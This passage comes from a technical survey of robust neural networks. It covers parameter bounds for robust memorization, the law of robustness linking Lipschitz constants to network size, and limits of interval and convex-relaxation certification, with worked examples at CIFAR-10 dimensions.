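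In the middle range, the balls are too large for one shift to keep them all clear of the walls. Kim and colleagues divide the points into groups of about 1/(ρ√d) and use a separate shift for each group. A group of g points needs about √g parameters, so the N/g groups together need about N/√g, which gives the formula in the table.

While the network processes one group, balls from other groups may cross cell walls, and a continuous network cannot round correctly near a wall. This causes the small error in the table, which Kim and colleagues define as the probability that a random point in the ball around a training example gets the wrong output. They can make this probability as small as they like, but a network with any nonzero error may still fail under attack, so the middle row does not give robust memorization in the strict sense. For zero error in this range, the best upper bound is Õ(N),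 which Kim and colleagues derive from Egosi and colleagues' construction. Adding units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold would also remove the error without increasing the order of the network's size.

For larger ρ, the network projects its input onto order ρ²d dimensions, just enough to keep the balls apart, and then checks the training points one by one, as the network of Yu and colleagues does. In m dimensions, this check takes about N layers of order m units each, which is order Nm² parameters. Substituting ρ²d for m gives Nd²ρ⁴.

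The figure of 5 × 10⁷ at ρ = 0.1 shows how the bound scales, but the proof does not give a network of that size. For ρ between 1/(5√d) and ⅓, the proof projects onto at least 600 ln N dimensions, about 6,500 in the example. The images have only 3,072 dimensions, so the proof skips the projection and uses the full-width network, which has trillions of parameters.

### What remains open

Combining the two lower bounds, Kim and colleagues show that the number of parameters must be at least of order

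(ρ² min(N, d) + 1)d + √N · min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d).

The upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithms, only in the lowest range of ρ. In the middle range with zero error, the upper bound is of order N, while the lower bound is of order √N for small d. In the highest range, when N is well above d and the width term dominates the lower bound, the bounds differ by a factor of about Nρ². In the example, this factor is 500 at ρ = 0.1, so the number of parameters needed lies between about 10⁵ and 5 × 10⁷. Near ρ = 1, the factor is 50,000.

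The necessary width is much better understood. When N exceeds d, it is of order ρ²d in the highest range, up to logarithmic factors, and at most logarithmic in N below that range. It remains open whether the network also needs on the order of (ρ²d)² parameters for every training point, or whether the points can share most of their parameters, as they do when ρ is tiny.

Counting only nonzero parameters lowers the upper bound to Õ(Ndρ²), or about 1.5 million at ρ = 0.1 with constants dropped. But it also removes the width term from the lower bound, because a wide layer can be sparse. For the dataset of basis vectors, 32 units that each add up 96 coordinates are robust at ρ = 0.1, and only 3,072 of the 98,304 entries in their weight matrix are nonzero. The remaining term in the lower bound comes from counting labelings and is about 225 at this ρ. Kim and colleagues prove that robust memorization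 at moderate ρ takes more parameters than ordinary memorization if zeros are counted, but if they are not, the proven lower bound is almost the same for both.

These bounds are for the ℓ2 norm, but Yang and colleagues measured the distances between image classes in ℓ∞. Kim and colleagues' upper bounds for ℓ∞ apply only when ρ is below 1/√d, which is 0.018 in the example. All the measured ratios are higher, so the relevant upper bound is still the O(Nd) nonzero parameters in Yu and colleagues' networks.

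The lower bound on width, however, is stronger in ℓ∞. Kim and colleagues show that the first layer may need min(N − 1, d) units for any ρ above ½, whereas Yu and colleagues had required ρ to be at least 0.8. The dataset is again the origin and the basis vectors. If the first layer has fewer than d units, W maps some nonzero vector z to zero, and we can scale z so that its largest coordinate in absolute value, say the jth, is 1. Then z/2 differs from eⱼ by at most ½ in every coordinate. The adversary can therefore perturb the origin and eⱼ so that they differ by exactly z/2, and the first layer then gives the same output for both.

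SVHN is in this range, with a measured ρ of 0.66 and 3,072 input coordinates. At least one dataset with the same ρ, number of points and dimension therefore needs a first layer of 3,072 units, although SVHN itself may need far fewer.

### Memorized balls and new images

None of these upper bounds guarantees anything about unseen data, as Li and colleagues say of their own construction. Their network assigns the label −1 to every input far from all positive training points, so it misclassifies any new positive example that is far from them. The memorizing network of Li and Li classifies new images accurately but not robustly.

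A bound of Õ(Nd) is consistent with the exponential lower bounds for whole distributions, because memorizing every position of the grid dataset would require N to be exponential in d.

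## Must a robust network be smooth, and what does smoothness cost?

A network that memorizes N balls must give the right label near each training point, but its output elsewhere is unrestricted. Limiting its Lipschitz constant L is stricter, because L bounds the steepness of the output everywhere. If the output at x has the right sign and absolute value m (the margin), changing the sign takes a perturbation of length at least m/L. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees robustness at every input with a large enough margin. It also requires more parameters, and for training sets with noisy labels a general formula gives the order of the number needed.

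### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider N random training pairs with labels between −1 and 1. The labels are partly random, and the noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input. No function can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data. A network whose mean squared training error is below σ² by a fixed amount has therefore fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every such network with p parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

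√(Nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Distances are in the ℓ2 norm, on a scale where a typical input has length 1.

The theorem also requires that the weights grow at most polynomially with N and d, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant on them. Precisely, any function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Points drawn uniformly from a sphere have this property, as do Gaussian points with variance 1/d per coordinate, for which c = 1. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

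With the dimensions of CIFAR-10, N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the formula gives the following values if we drop constants and logarithms:

| Parameters | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 15 million | 3.2 |
| 150 million | 1 |

By the usual rule of thumb, N parameters are enough to satisfy N equations. Satisfying them while keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded takes about d times as many parameters, for a total of 1.5 × 10⁸ here.

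For random points on the unit sphere, a simple construction shows that order Nd parameters are also enough. If N is at most polynomial in d, all the points are at least 1 apart with high probability. The construction places a bump on each training point, with the label as its height, that falls to zero at distance ½. The bumps do not overlap, so their sum has Lipschitz constant 2, and storing the points and labels takes N(d + 1) numbers. With fewer parameters, p, the data can first be projected onto p/N dimensions. This multiplies distances by about √(p/(Nd)), so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of √(Nd/p), as in the law. For example, projecting onto 30 dimensions reduces the parameter count to 1.5 million and makes the bumps about ten times as steep.

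### Why small families of smooth functions cannot fit noise

The proof first bounds the probability that a single function f, with Lipschitz constant L and fixed before the data are drawn, fits random labels +1 and −1 on Gaussian inputs. If the mean of f is at most 0, then f can equal 1 only at inputs where it exceeds its mean by at least 1. By isoperimetry, such inputs have probability at most exp(−d/(2L²)). About half of the N labels are +1, so f fits all of them with probability at most about exp(−Nd/(4L²)). If the mean is positive, the same argument works for the labels −1.

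If a network's weights are bounded, we can round them to a fine grid, and each of the infinitely many functions the network can produce is then close to one of about exp(p log(…)) functions. The probability that at least one of these fits the data is at most their number times exp(−Nd/(4L²)), which is negligible unless L is at least of order √(Nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. For networks that fit the noise only partly, Bubeck and Sellke use the same method to bound the probability that the outputs correlate with the label noise, instead of the probability of an exact fit.

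The dropped constants change the estimate substantially. If every weight has 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32p) networks with a given architecture, and no rounding is needed. An exact fit with L = 2 then requires 32p ln 2 to be at least Nd/16, which in the example means about 430,000 parameters. The formula without constants would give 38 million. The 1.5 × 10⁸ figure therefore illustrates how the required number of parameters scales and is not a proven minimum for CIFAR-10.

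The law still applies to a large network that is compressed after training. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, s log p replaces p in the formula, so the zero weights barely lower the bound. For a network of depth D, the general bound weakens to √(Nd/(Dp)), but the factor D nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays polynomial.

### Effective dimension and label noise

The right value for d is probably an effective dimension smaller than the pixel count. Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to hold with such a dimension, and they prove this for data on surfaces with sufficiently positive Ricci curvature. With an effective dimension of 40, the 50,000 images would need only about 2 million parameters. The effective dimension also depends on the size of the surface, since a sphere of radius r < 1 behaves like a unit sphere of dimension d/r².

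The uncertainty about the effective dimension is large enough to change the conclusion. For ImageNet, with 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count and arrive at 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The networks trained robustly on ImageNet by then had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest that those networks may have been too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, and with that value the law requires only 5.6 × 10⁸ parameters, which some of those networks already had. They call this discussion highly speculative.

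The theorem depends on label noise. Without it, the labels might follow a smooth function that a small network can compute, and fitting them smoothly would then need few parameters. If the classes are separated, each input has only one possible label, so σ² is zero and the law gives no bound. The law does apply to a separated training set whose labels are partly random, because random points on a sphere are far apart whatever their labels. To apply this law about memorizing noise to real datasets, Bubeck and Sellke propose reading σ² as the error that good ordinary models still make, a couple of percent for MNIST, but this interpretation is not part of the theorem. They also point out that the law would not apply if training stopped once the error reached the noise level.

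### Two layers with arbitrary weights

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered random labels on random points of the unit sphere. They conjectured that any such network with k hidden units that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(N/k), however large its weights are. Since k units have about kd parameters, this is √(Nd/p) again. About N/d units are enough to fit the labels, which is 16 in the example, but the conjecture would then force a Lipschitz constant of about 55. With one unit per training point, the network

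f(x) = Σ 10yᵢ σ(xᵢ·x − 0.9)

fits the data and has Lipschitz constant 10 on the sphere, because in high dimensions each unit is active near only one training point and no two are active at once.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the lower bound only in special cases, such as N ≈ d, or with the Lipschitz constant replaced by a larger quantity computed from the weights. A few months later, *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved that networks with several layers and bounded weights also need extra parameters to keep the Lipschitz constant bounded. Bubeck and Sellke then proved the conjectured rate for polynomially bounded weights. Their theorem excludes arbitrary weights because a finite grid cannot cover an unbounded set of them.

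Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, closed this gap in July 2026 for ReLU networks and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations. The bound is

L ≥ constant × √(N/(k log(kNd))),

so it matches the conjecture up to one logarithm. Instead of covering the possible weights, Shmalo covers the functions that the network can compute. This works because of a rigidity lemma.

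To prove the lemma, we write the network as an affine function plus a sum of terms αⱼσ(uⱼ·x − tⱼ), where each uⱼ has length 1, and merge any units that bend the function along the same hyperplane. We then choose a point on the jth hyperplane that lies on none of the others. Every other unit is affine near this point, so the slope in direction uⱼ changes by αⱼ across the hyperplane. Both slopes lie between −L and L, so |αⱼ| ≤ 2L.

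Very large weights must then either cancel completely or make the function steep. In one dimension, 10⁶σ(x) − 10⁶σ(x) is zero, and merging removes both units. If we shift the second unit to 10⁶σ(x − 0.001), the function rises with slope 10⁶ between the two kinks. We can therefore always rewrite a network with Lipschitz constant L so that its coefficients are bounded in terms of L, k and d, and a finite grid covers all such networks.

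On the sphere, the lemma needs at least three dimensions. In two dimensions, the sphere is a circle, and each line meets it in only two points. If four lines form the sides of a quadrilateral whose corners lie on the circle, two lines pass through each corner and their kinks can nearly cancel. A smooth activation function s causes a different problem, because the difference quotient (s(t + h) − s(t))/h has weights of size 1/h but stays smooth as h shrinks. For general activations, Shmalo proves the conjecture only at small widths, such as a single unit.

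It is also unknown whether two-layer networks can achieve a Lipschitz constant of order √(N/k) when k is much smaller than N. In a small experiment with N = 192 and d = 24, Shmalo trained networks to fit random labels while penalizing steepness. Increasing the width from 24 to 384 units lowered the measured Lipschitz constant only from 5.5 to 4.75, while √(N/k) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. Smoother solutions may exist that training did not find.

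### Hiding the labels in one huge weight

The law can fail for networks with three layers and weights of unlimited size. Bubeck and Sellke construct such a network with a single adjustable parameter, a, that computes the ℓth function on a fixed list when a = ℓ. The signs of the d coordinates divide the sphere into 2ᵈ cells. For every way to label these cells, the list contains a function with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2) that matches the labels except near the cell boundaries.

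If N is at most 2ᵈ/100, most random training points have a cell to themselves. Some function on the list then labels at least three quarters of the points correctly, so its error is well below the noise level. For d = 40 and ten billion points, the law would require a Lipschitz constant of about 630,000 for one parameter, whereas d^(3/2) is about 250. The selected function stays smooth because the size of a affects which function the network computes but not how steep that function is. The list has 2 to the power 2ᵈ entries, so a needs about 2ᵈ binary digits, one for the label of each cell. In effect, the network stores the labels in a single weight, like the memorizing networks of Vardi and colleagues.

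However, the example does not use ReLUs. Its activation function comes from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which expresses any continuous function of several variables through sums of functions of one variable. Bubeck and Sellke cannot describe this activation function explicitly, and they leave open whether a ReLU network could provide such an example. Shmalo's conclusion that the law needs bounded weights from depth three onwards is therefore proven for general activation functions but not for ReLU networks.

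### Data without isoperimetry

The factor d in the law comes entirely from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this condition and allows any distribution in the unit ball. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then falls to order √(N/p), so about N parameters might be enough for a bounded constant. The paper does not show that such networks exist for every distribution.

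Wu and colleagues also prove that a network of any size needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order N^(1/d) to fit N training points in d dimensions below the noise level. This holds because many points in a low-dimensional ball must lie close together, and some close pairs have different noisy labels. For N = 50,000, N^(1/d) is about 3 when d = 10 but only 1.004 when d = 3,072, so the bound matters only for low-dimensional data or training sets exponentially large in d.

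Log-concave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm, fall between these cases. Some of them, such as a product of Laplace distributions, have heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves that the original rate still holds for suitably scaled log-concave data if Q ≤ 61N, where Q is roughly p times a logarithm. One version of the theorem is weaker by a factor of √(log d), which a recently announced proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture removes.

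The condition on Q excludes the very large networks that the original law requires for a bounded Lipschitz constant. In the example, the condition allows Q up to about 3 million, where √(Nd/Q) is still 7. For larger networks, Peter's bound is weaker and decreases faster, like N√d/Q. On the same scale, it reaches 1 at Q of about 22 million, compared with 154 million for the original law. Peter constructs log-concave data for which this weaker bound is right, but only for Q above 2²⁸N. The original law's stronger bound may still hold for networks of realistic size.

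### Robust classifiers can be steep

A classifier's Lipschitz constant L is informative only relative to its margin m, as the ratio m/L. Dividing the output by 1,000 divides both L and m by 1,000 and leaves every label unchanged. The law avoids this problem by requiring outputs close to the labels, which fixes the margin.

Even a tiny ratio m/L does not rule out robustness. If the two classes are the points −1 and +1 on a line, the network

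σ(1000x + 1) − σ(1000x − 1) − 1

equals −1 up to x = −0.001 and 1 from x = 0.001 onwards. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, so m/L guarantees robustness only up to 0.001. But the network is steep only in the middle, where there are no data, and it withstands every perturbation shorter than 1.

A robust network therefore need not be smooth. The signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is always a smooth function with the same labels. It has Lipschitz constant 1, and its margin is at least δ wherever the classifier is robust. However, computing this distance may take a much larger network than computing the label, and networks built to have Lipschitz constant 1 may also need to be much larger.

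The law implies a minimum size for networks that get their robustness from smoothness alone. For outputs of ±1, the ratio m/L guarantees robustness to perturbations of length δ only if L is at most 1/δ, and the law then requires at least order Ndδ² parameters. Random points on the unit sphere are about √2 apart, so ε is about 0.7, and Ndδ² is of the same order as Ndρ². The best known upper bound for robust memorization, from Kim and colleagues, is also of this order, at Õ(Ndρ²) nonzero parameters. A network that robustly memorized such data with far fewer nonzero parameters would have to be steep somewhere, at least if its weights and depth were moderate. Nobody has ruled out such networks, because the proven lower bound on nonzero parameters for robust memorization is far smaller than Ndρ².

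### Distance to the boundary instead of steepness

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with a quantity that rescaling cannot change. They call the average distance from an input to the decision boundary the class stability, S. Their theorem assumes isoperimetry and a finite family of classifiers, with p defined as the logarithm of the family's size and at least as large as N. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest expected error in the family, then S is at most of order √(p/(Nd)). With p close to N, this is 1/√d, or 0.018 in the example. Stability that does not shrink with the dimension requires p of order Nd, as in the original law. For infinite families of networks, they prove a similar bound on the average of |f(x)|/L, which is never larger than S.

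Isoperimetry also keeps the stability S small. Under the Gaussian distribution with d = 3,072, any two sets that each have probability one half come within 0.06 of each other. A classifier that assigns both labels equally often therefore has a stability of order 1/√d, however many parameters it has. A classifier with a stability of ½ must give almost all inputs the same label, for example by using the other label only in small balls around training points. The theorem is more informative for mixtures, where each class can have its own component far from the others. Von Berg and colleagues say that their proof extends to mixtures. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability increased with network width.

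### Smooth on the training set, wrong on new data

The law relates the Lipschitz constant L to the error on training data. Bubeck and Sellke describe the connection to robust error on new data as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* takes a step towards an answer with an inequality. If the mean squared training error is t, an adversary of radius δ can raise it to at most (√t + Lδ)², since no output moves by more than Lδ. On new data, the squared error is at least σ² even without an adversary. If the labels are random signs, so that σ² = 1, a network with t = 0.25 and Lδ = 0.2 has an error under attack of at most 0.49 on the training set but at least 1 on new data.

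Making this network smoother lowers the first number but leaves the second at 1 or more. A small Lipschitz constant thus makes whatever the network has learned, including the noise, more stable under perturbation. *Does Order Matter* also derives two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, one of order N^(1/d) and another that depends on the adversary's radius. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, so they do not show how robust test error changes with network size.

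Reaching the size in the law does not guarantee smoothness, either. Peter cites work by Bombari and coauthors showing that random features models, in which only the last layer is trained, stay sensitive to perturbations no matter how large the models are.

The law's polynomial size requirement does not conflict with the exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues. Their labels have no noise, so the law does not apply to their setting, and their bound concerns robustness on a whole distribution instead of smoothness when fitting N training points.

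## Can the robustness of the network be proved at the same size?

If a network is robust but steep in places, its Lipschitz constant is too large to prove robustness, but a complete verifier can prove it. The verifier checks the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that occur near an input, and either finds an adversarial example or shows that there is none. This requires no change to the network, but the number of combinations can double with every unit. Faster methods only compute bounds on the output. These bounds always hold but may be too loose to determine the label, so proving robustness with a fast method may require a different network, perhaps a larger one.

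### How interval bounds become loose

The simplest fast method is interval analysis. It starts with the box of all inputs that an ℓ∞ adversary can reach and computes lower and upper bounds for every unit, layer by layer. If one quantity lies in [a, b] and another in [c, d], their sum lies in [a + c, b + d]. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the bounds, and a ReLU turns [a, b] into [σ(a), σ(b)].

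The following two networks have two ReLUs each and compute the same function, which is 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there:

f(x) = 1 − σ(x) + σ(x − 1) and g(x) = σ(1 − σ(x)).

Suppose that outputs below ½ mean the label −1, that a data point with this label is at x = 2, and that δ = 0.8. The attacked input lies in [1.2, 2.8], where both networks output exactly 0. For f, interval analysis bounds σ(x) by [1.2, 2.8] and σ(x − 1) by [0.2, 1.8]. The resulting bounds on the output are [−1.6, 1.6], which include values above ½, so the proof fails. An output of 1.6 would require σ(x) = 1.2 and σ(x − 1) = 1.8 for the same x, which is impossible, but interval analysis doesn't track that both units have the same input. For g, interval analysis bounds 1 − σ(x) by [−1.8, −0.2], and the outer ReLU maps this interval to exactly 0, so the proof succeeds with no additional units.

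In deeper networks the looseness can multiply. The first ball indicator in the background section computes |t| as σ(t) + σ(−t). For t between −δ and δ, interval analysis bounds |t| by 2δ instead of δ. Each round of pairwise maxima, computed as a + σ(b − a), then doubles the bound. With 1,024 coordinates there are ten rounds, so the bound on the distance from the centre is 2,048δ, although the true maximum is δ.

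### Memorization with a proof

The one-layer indicator of Yu and colleagues does not have this problem. It adds up the excesses σ(xᵢ − cᵢ − δ) + σ(cᵢ − xᵢ − δ). Throughout the box of radius δ around the centre c, neither ReLU ever receives a positive input, so interval analysis gives exactly 0 for every excess. At an attacked point of the other class, at least one excess has a lower bound of 2ε − 2δ or more. With one further ReLU,

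I(x) = σ(1 − (sum of the excesses)/(2ε − 2δ)),

interval analysis therefore gives exactly 1 on the first box and exactly 0 on the second.

If we sum yᵢIᵢ(x) over all training points as before, interval analysis proves that the output is at least 1 around every positive point and at most −1 around every negative one. The network has N(6d + 2) nonzero parameters, or about 920 million for the dimensions of CIFAR-10. The construction works for every ρ below 1, and its size is still O(Nd), the best known order for robust memorization in the ℓ∞ norm. With wider indicators, the same proof applies to the network that places one ball on each patch of data. So in the ℓ∞ norm, requiring provable robustness does not raise the order of these upper bounds.

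The ℓ2 norm is less convenient, because the smallest box around a ball of radius δ has corners at distance δ√d from its center. Interval analysis of that box may fail even if the network is robust on the whole ball. One can cover the ball with smaller boxes, but in high dimensions this requires very many of them.

### Accurate bounds on every box

The memorizing network has useful bounds only near the training points. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set and every tolerance τ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the set are within τ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. In their example, f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2] and τ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], f ranges from −2 to 2, and interval analysis of the network gives [−2, 1.2].

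The proof cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height τ/2. For each slice, a subnetwork outputs 1 where f is clearly above the slice, 0 where f is clearly below it, and a value between 0 and 1 elsewhere. On a given box, slices well below the range of f contribute exactly 1, and slices well above it contribute exactly 0. A slice inside the range contributes the interval [0, 1], which is correct because f passes through the slice. Only a few slices at the two ends of the range cause an error, so the total error stays small however many slices there are.

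Each subnetwork adds up bumps and cuts the sum off at 1. It uses a bump for every larger grid-aligned box on which f is high enough, rather than one for each small grid cell, because an input box may extend over many cells. Any input box in this region then fits under the flat top of a single bump.

Baader and colleagues leave the total size to future work, but we can bound the number of bumps. To approximate the distance classifier closely enough for CIFAR-10, the grid needs 28 values per axis. There are 406 ways to choose a lower and an upper end from these values on each axis, so a slice may need up to 406³⁰⁷², or about 10⁸⁰¹³, bumps, compared with about 10³⁶¹³ grid points for ordinary interpolation.

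The number of ReLUs in each bump grows only linearly with the dimension m. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to most common activation functions and reduced this number from 10m − 3 to 4m + 2. (Baader and colleagues count 6m − 1, but their subnetwork for the minimum of two numbers has four ReLUs, which gives 10m − 3.) The number of bumps is still exponential in m.

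Wang and colleagues also show that there is no efficient way to find such networks in general. Finding the minimum and maximum of a network from [0, 1]ᵐ to [0, 1] to within ½ is trivial, since ½ is always close enough to both. For any smaller tolerance the problem is NP-hard, because a network can encode a logical formula so that its maximum is clearly above ½ if some assignment satisfies the formula and clearly below ½ otherwise.

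A variant of this argument also bounds the size. A network with polynomially many parameters can take a description of a formula and truth values for its variables, and output whether the values satisfy the formula. If we fix the description and let every truth value range over [0, 1], accurate bounds on the output show whether the formula is satisfiable. If a polynomial-size network computing this function had weights of moderate precision and accurate interval bounds on every box, it would therefore give polynomial-size circuits for satisfiability, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. So for some functions, accurate bounds on all boxes almost certainly require more than a polynomial increase in size. A robust classifier needs much less, since its bounds only have to determine the label on boxes around the data.

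### Finite arithmetic

These theorems are about exact real numbers, and their proofs use weights that a computer may be unable to store. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a version for networks that round after every operation, as real software does. For any target function on [−1, 1]ᵈ, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds on every box equal the exact minimum and maximum of the target rounded to floating-point values. So for every robust floating-point classifier, there is a network that gives the same answers and that interval analysis can prove robust.

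Rounding makes this stronger result possible. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, (x + 100) − 100 is 0 for x = 0.3 and 1 for x = 0.7, since 100.3 rounds to 100 and 100.7 rounds to 101. Additions alone can therefore produce a step function, and the theorem holds even for networks whose activation function is the identity. Over the real numbers, such networks can compute only affine functions.

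But a theorem that covers every target function must allow for enormous networks. Even with a single input coordinate, there are about 2.1 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between −1 and 1, and an architecture that can assign them arbitrary yes-or-no labels needs at least 67 million 32-bit parameters. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the input dimension d.

### Three points that defeat interval analysis

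In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) require that interval analysis prove the network robust, which is more than the memorizing network above provides. They place three points at −2, 0 and 2 with labels −1, +1 and −1, so ε = 1. For every ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, there is a radius below 1 at which interval analysis fails to prove it robust at one or more of these points.

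A network that is robust at all these radii must output 0 at −1 and at 1, where the neighbouring balls meet. By the main lemma, if a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, then the bounds from interval analysis include this value for some box strictly between them. So at some radius below 1, the bounds around the middle point include 0 and the proof fails.

For 1 − σ(x) − σ(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, interval analysis gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r at radius r, so the proof fails when r ≥ ½. With the indicator network 2I(x) − 1, centred at 0 and built for δ = 0.9, interval analysis succeeds for every radius below 0.95. Choosing δ closer to 1 moves this limit closer to 1 without adding units. The theorem rules out only a single network for which interval analysis succeeds at all radii below 1.

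Their second theorem applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It considers points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. For ρ up to 1, no such network, however wide, can output the exact labels and also have an interval proof of robustness if there are at least 2/ρ + 5 points (with 2/ρ rounded up). At ρ = 0.1, this means 25 or more points. The interval bounds become loose because a unit σ(x − t) stays active everywhere to the right of t. In a zigzag with slopes 1 and −1, each turn needs a unit with a weight of magnitude 2. To the right of five turns, interval analysis adds these magnitudes to the initial slope and gets 1 + 5 × 2 = 11. It therefore bounds the effect of a 0.1 perturbation at 1.1, when the true effect is at most 0.1. A second hidden layer removes the problem, as the indicator network shows.

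Mirman and colleagues use these limits to explain why certified accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy. Their explanation seems doubtful for images, because the ρ measured by Yang and colleagues is at most 0.66, and at any fixed ρ below 1 a network with two hidden layers can memorize the training set with an interval proof of robustness.

### Keeping track of how units are related

Convex relaxations are more precise because they keep linear relations between units. When a ReLU's input v ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the triangle relaxation requires the output to be at least 0, at least v, and at most u(v − l)/(u − l), the straight line between the endpoints. It treats a unit that is always active as the identity. For the first two-unit network on [1.2, 2.8], this gives 1 − x + (x − 1) = 0, so the proof that failed with intervals succeeds.

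Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which piecewise-linear functions some ReLU network can represent so that the bounds are exact on every box. For functions of one variable they give these answers:

| Method | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise-linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | yes | no | no |
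| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron relaxation, which treats the units of a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes |

With two variables, the triangle relaxation fails even for max(x, y), which is convex and monotone. The obvious network is y + σ(x − y). On the unit square, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the relaxation allows σ(x − y) to be as large as (x − y + 1)/2. The bound on the output at x = y = 1 is then 3/2, while the true maximum is 1.

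No larger network avoids this. Any ReLU network that computes the maximum has finitely many linear pieces, so there is a point on the line x = y near which its units switch only on that line or not at all. On a small enough box around this point, the proof replaces the whole network, layer by layer, with a single ReLU plus an affine term, and no replacement loosens the bounds. Up to shifting and scaling, the result is the network y + σ(x − y), whose bound is too high.

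Treating the units jointly removes the error in this example. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that a multi-neuron relaxation keeps the constraint x ≤ 1, which implies σ(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and so gives the exact maximum of 1. But they also prove that no such relaxation is exact for all networks, even if it uses the tightest possible convex set for each layer. In their example, the first layer maps a square to a set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on that set. Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint, where the value is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

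Mao and colleagues then show that adding a few ReLUs to any network makes the bounds exact again, and they contrast this with the impossibility result for the triangle relaxation. But the two results have different requirements. Mao and colleagues need exact bounds on one given box, and they get them by cutting off the output at its true minimum and maximum on that box. The same trick works for the triangle relaxation and even for interval analysis. For example, on the unit square, 1 − σ(1 − y − σ(x − y)) still equals max(x, y), and its interval bounds are exactly 0 and 1. But this trick requires already knowing the exact range, which the verifier was supposed to find.

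Classification does not require exact bounds, because a classifier with a margin tolerates some error. Baader, Mirman and Vechev's theorem provides bounds as close to exact as we like, even for max(x, y) and using only intervals. The remaining obstacle is the size of the network.

### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

Another approach is to design the network with a fixed bound on its Lipschitz constant. If every layer has Lipschitz constant at most 1, so does the whole network, and computing the output once gives a certificate. With two classes, the certified radius is |f(x)|. With one score per class and the ℓ2 norm, it is the difference between the two highest scores, divided by √2.

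In the ℓ2 norm, an affine layer has Lipschitz constant at most 1 if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector. ReLU also has Lipschitz constant 1, but a chain of such layers cannot compute |x|. Suppose one did so on [−1, 1]. The slope of the network at a point is the product of its weight matrices, with the entries of inactive units set to zero after each layer. The first matrix is a vector of length at most 1, and no later step lengthens it. Since the final slope is 1 or −1, no step may shorten it either, so the ReLUs never set a nonzero entry to zero. Every unit whose input changes with x must therefore be active both at a point p just above −1 and at a point q just below 1. In the first layer, the inputs are affine functions of x. If such a function is positive at p and q, it is positive between them, so the layer is affine on [p, q]. The inputs of the second layer are then affine too,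 and the same argument applies to each later layer. The whole network is therefore affine on [p, q], which is a contradiction because |x| is not affine there.

The usual network for |x|, σ(x) + σ(−x), has weight vectors of length √2 in both layers. Scaling them down to length 1 gives |x|/2, which halves every certified radius.

The GroupSort activation fixes this problem. It divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values in each group in descending order. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it never shortens the slope vector. To compute |x|, the first layer turns x into x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 combine them into |x|. The weight vectors of both layers have length 1.

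The network 1 − |x| also works for the three points on which interval analysis fails. Its outputs there are −1, 1 and −1, and its Lipschitz constant is 1, which certifies robustness at every radius below 1.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the same idea extends to any training set. An affine layer has Lipschitz constant at most 1 if the absolute values of each unit's weights sum to at most 1, so copying the input doesn't increase the Lipschitz constant. Sorting pairs of numbers gives absolute values, maxima and minima, which are enough to compute the distance classifier, multiplied by ε, with O(Nd) nonzero parameters. Its margin on the training set is then at least ε, so the same network can be certified on that set for every ρ below 1. The construction fails in the ℓ2 norm because copying the input N times multiplies its length by √N.

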